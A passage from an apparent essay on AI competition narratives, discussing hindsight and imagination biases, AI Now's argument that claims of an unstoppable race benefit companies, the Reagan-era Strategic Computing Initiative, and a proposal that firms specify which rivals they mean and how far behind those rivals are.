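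Scenarios can help here. In 1977 Fischhoff and Paul Slovic found that hindsight had less effect on people who first explained how things could have turned out differently. Writing a second ending to a story about competition does much the same. But imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they then thought that candidate more likely to win. A writer who imagines ten different treaties, but never a slow change in how companies work, may become more certain that there will be a treaty, even while growing less certain which one.

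### Who gains from calling a race unstoppable

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that AI companies profit when people think the technology's course is inevitable. On this view, if one company doesn't build artificial general intelligence, another will. This belief attracts investment and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" even though AI already affects their citizens. AI Now thinks warnings about extinction often have the same effect, because they make AI seem all-powerful and suggest that America must build it before China does. Its doubts about how much AI models could do now look mistaken, but its argument about who benefits doesn't depend on them.

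AI Now gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. Hopes for new weapons and fear that Japan would dominate AI helped to justify the spending. The programme failed to meet its own goals, and Japan never dominated AI. A government can therefore feel intense competitive pressure from a rival that turns out not to be close, and change what it does without losing anything to that rival. This differs from Alchian's model, in which real losses eliminate companies that fall behind.

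A claim can be true even if it benefits the person making it or makes an appealing story. Anthropic had a commercial reason to say that pausing alone would achieve little, but it was often right, judging by the formula for the most a leader can gain by stopping. Leaders can also benefit from telling the opposite story. Meindl and colleagues suggested that leaders help to create an illusion of control, and chief executives who say that everything depends on careful developers are also giving investors and governments a reason to trust them.

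Companies' claims about competition can at least be made specific enough to check. A company that says "if we don't, someone else will" can name the competitor, say how many months behind it is and explain whether it could catch up without copying the company's work. In the Pentagon's case, there were several competitors, about seven months behind. A company that can't give these details is asking others to accept a prediction about its rivals as an excuse for its own decision.
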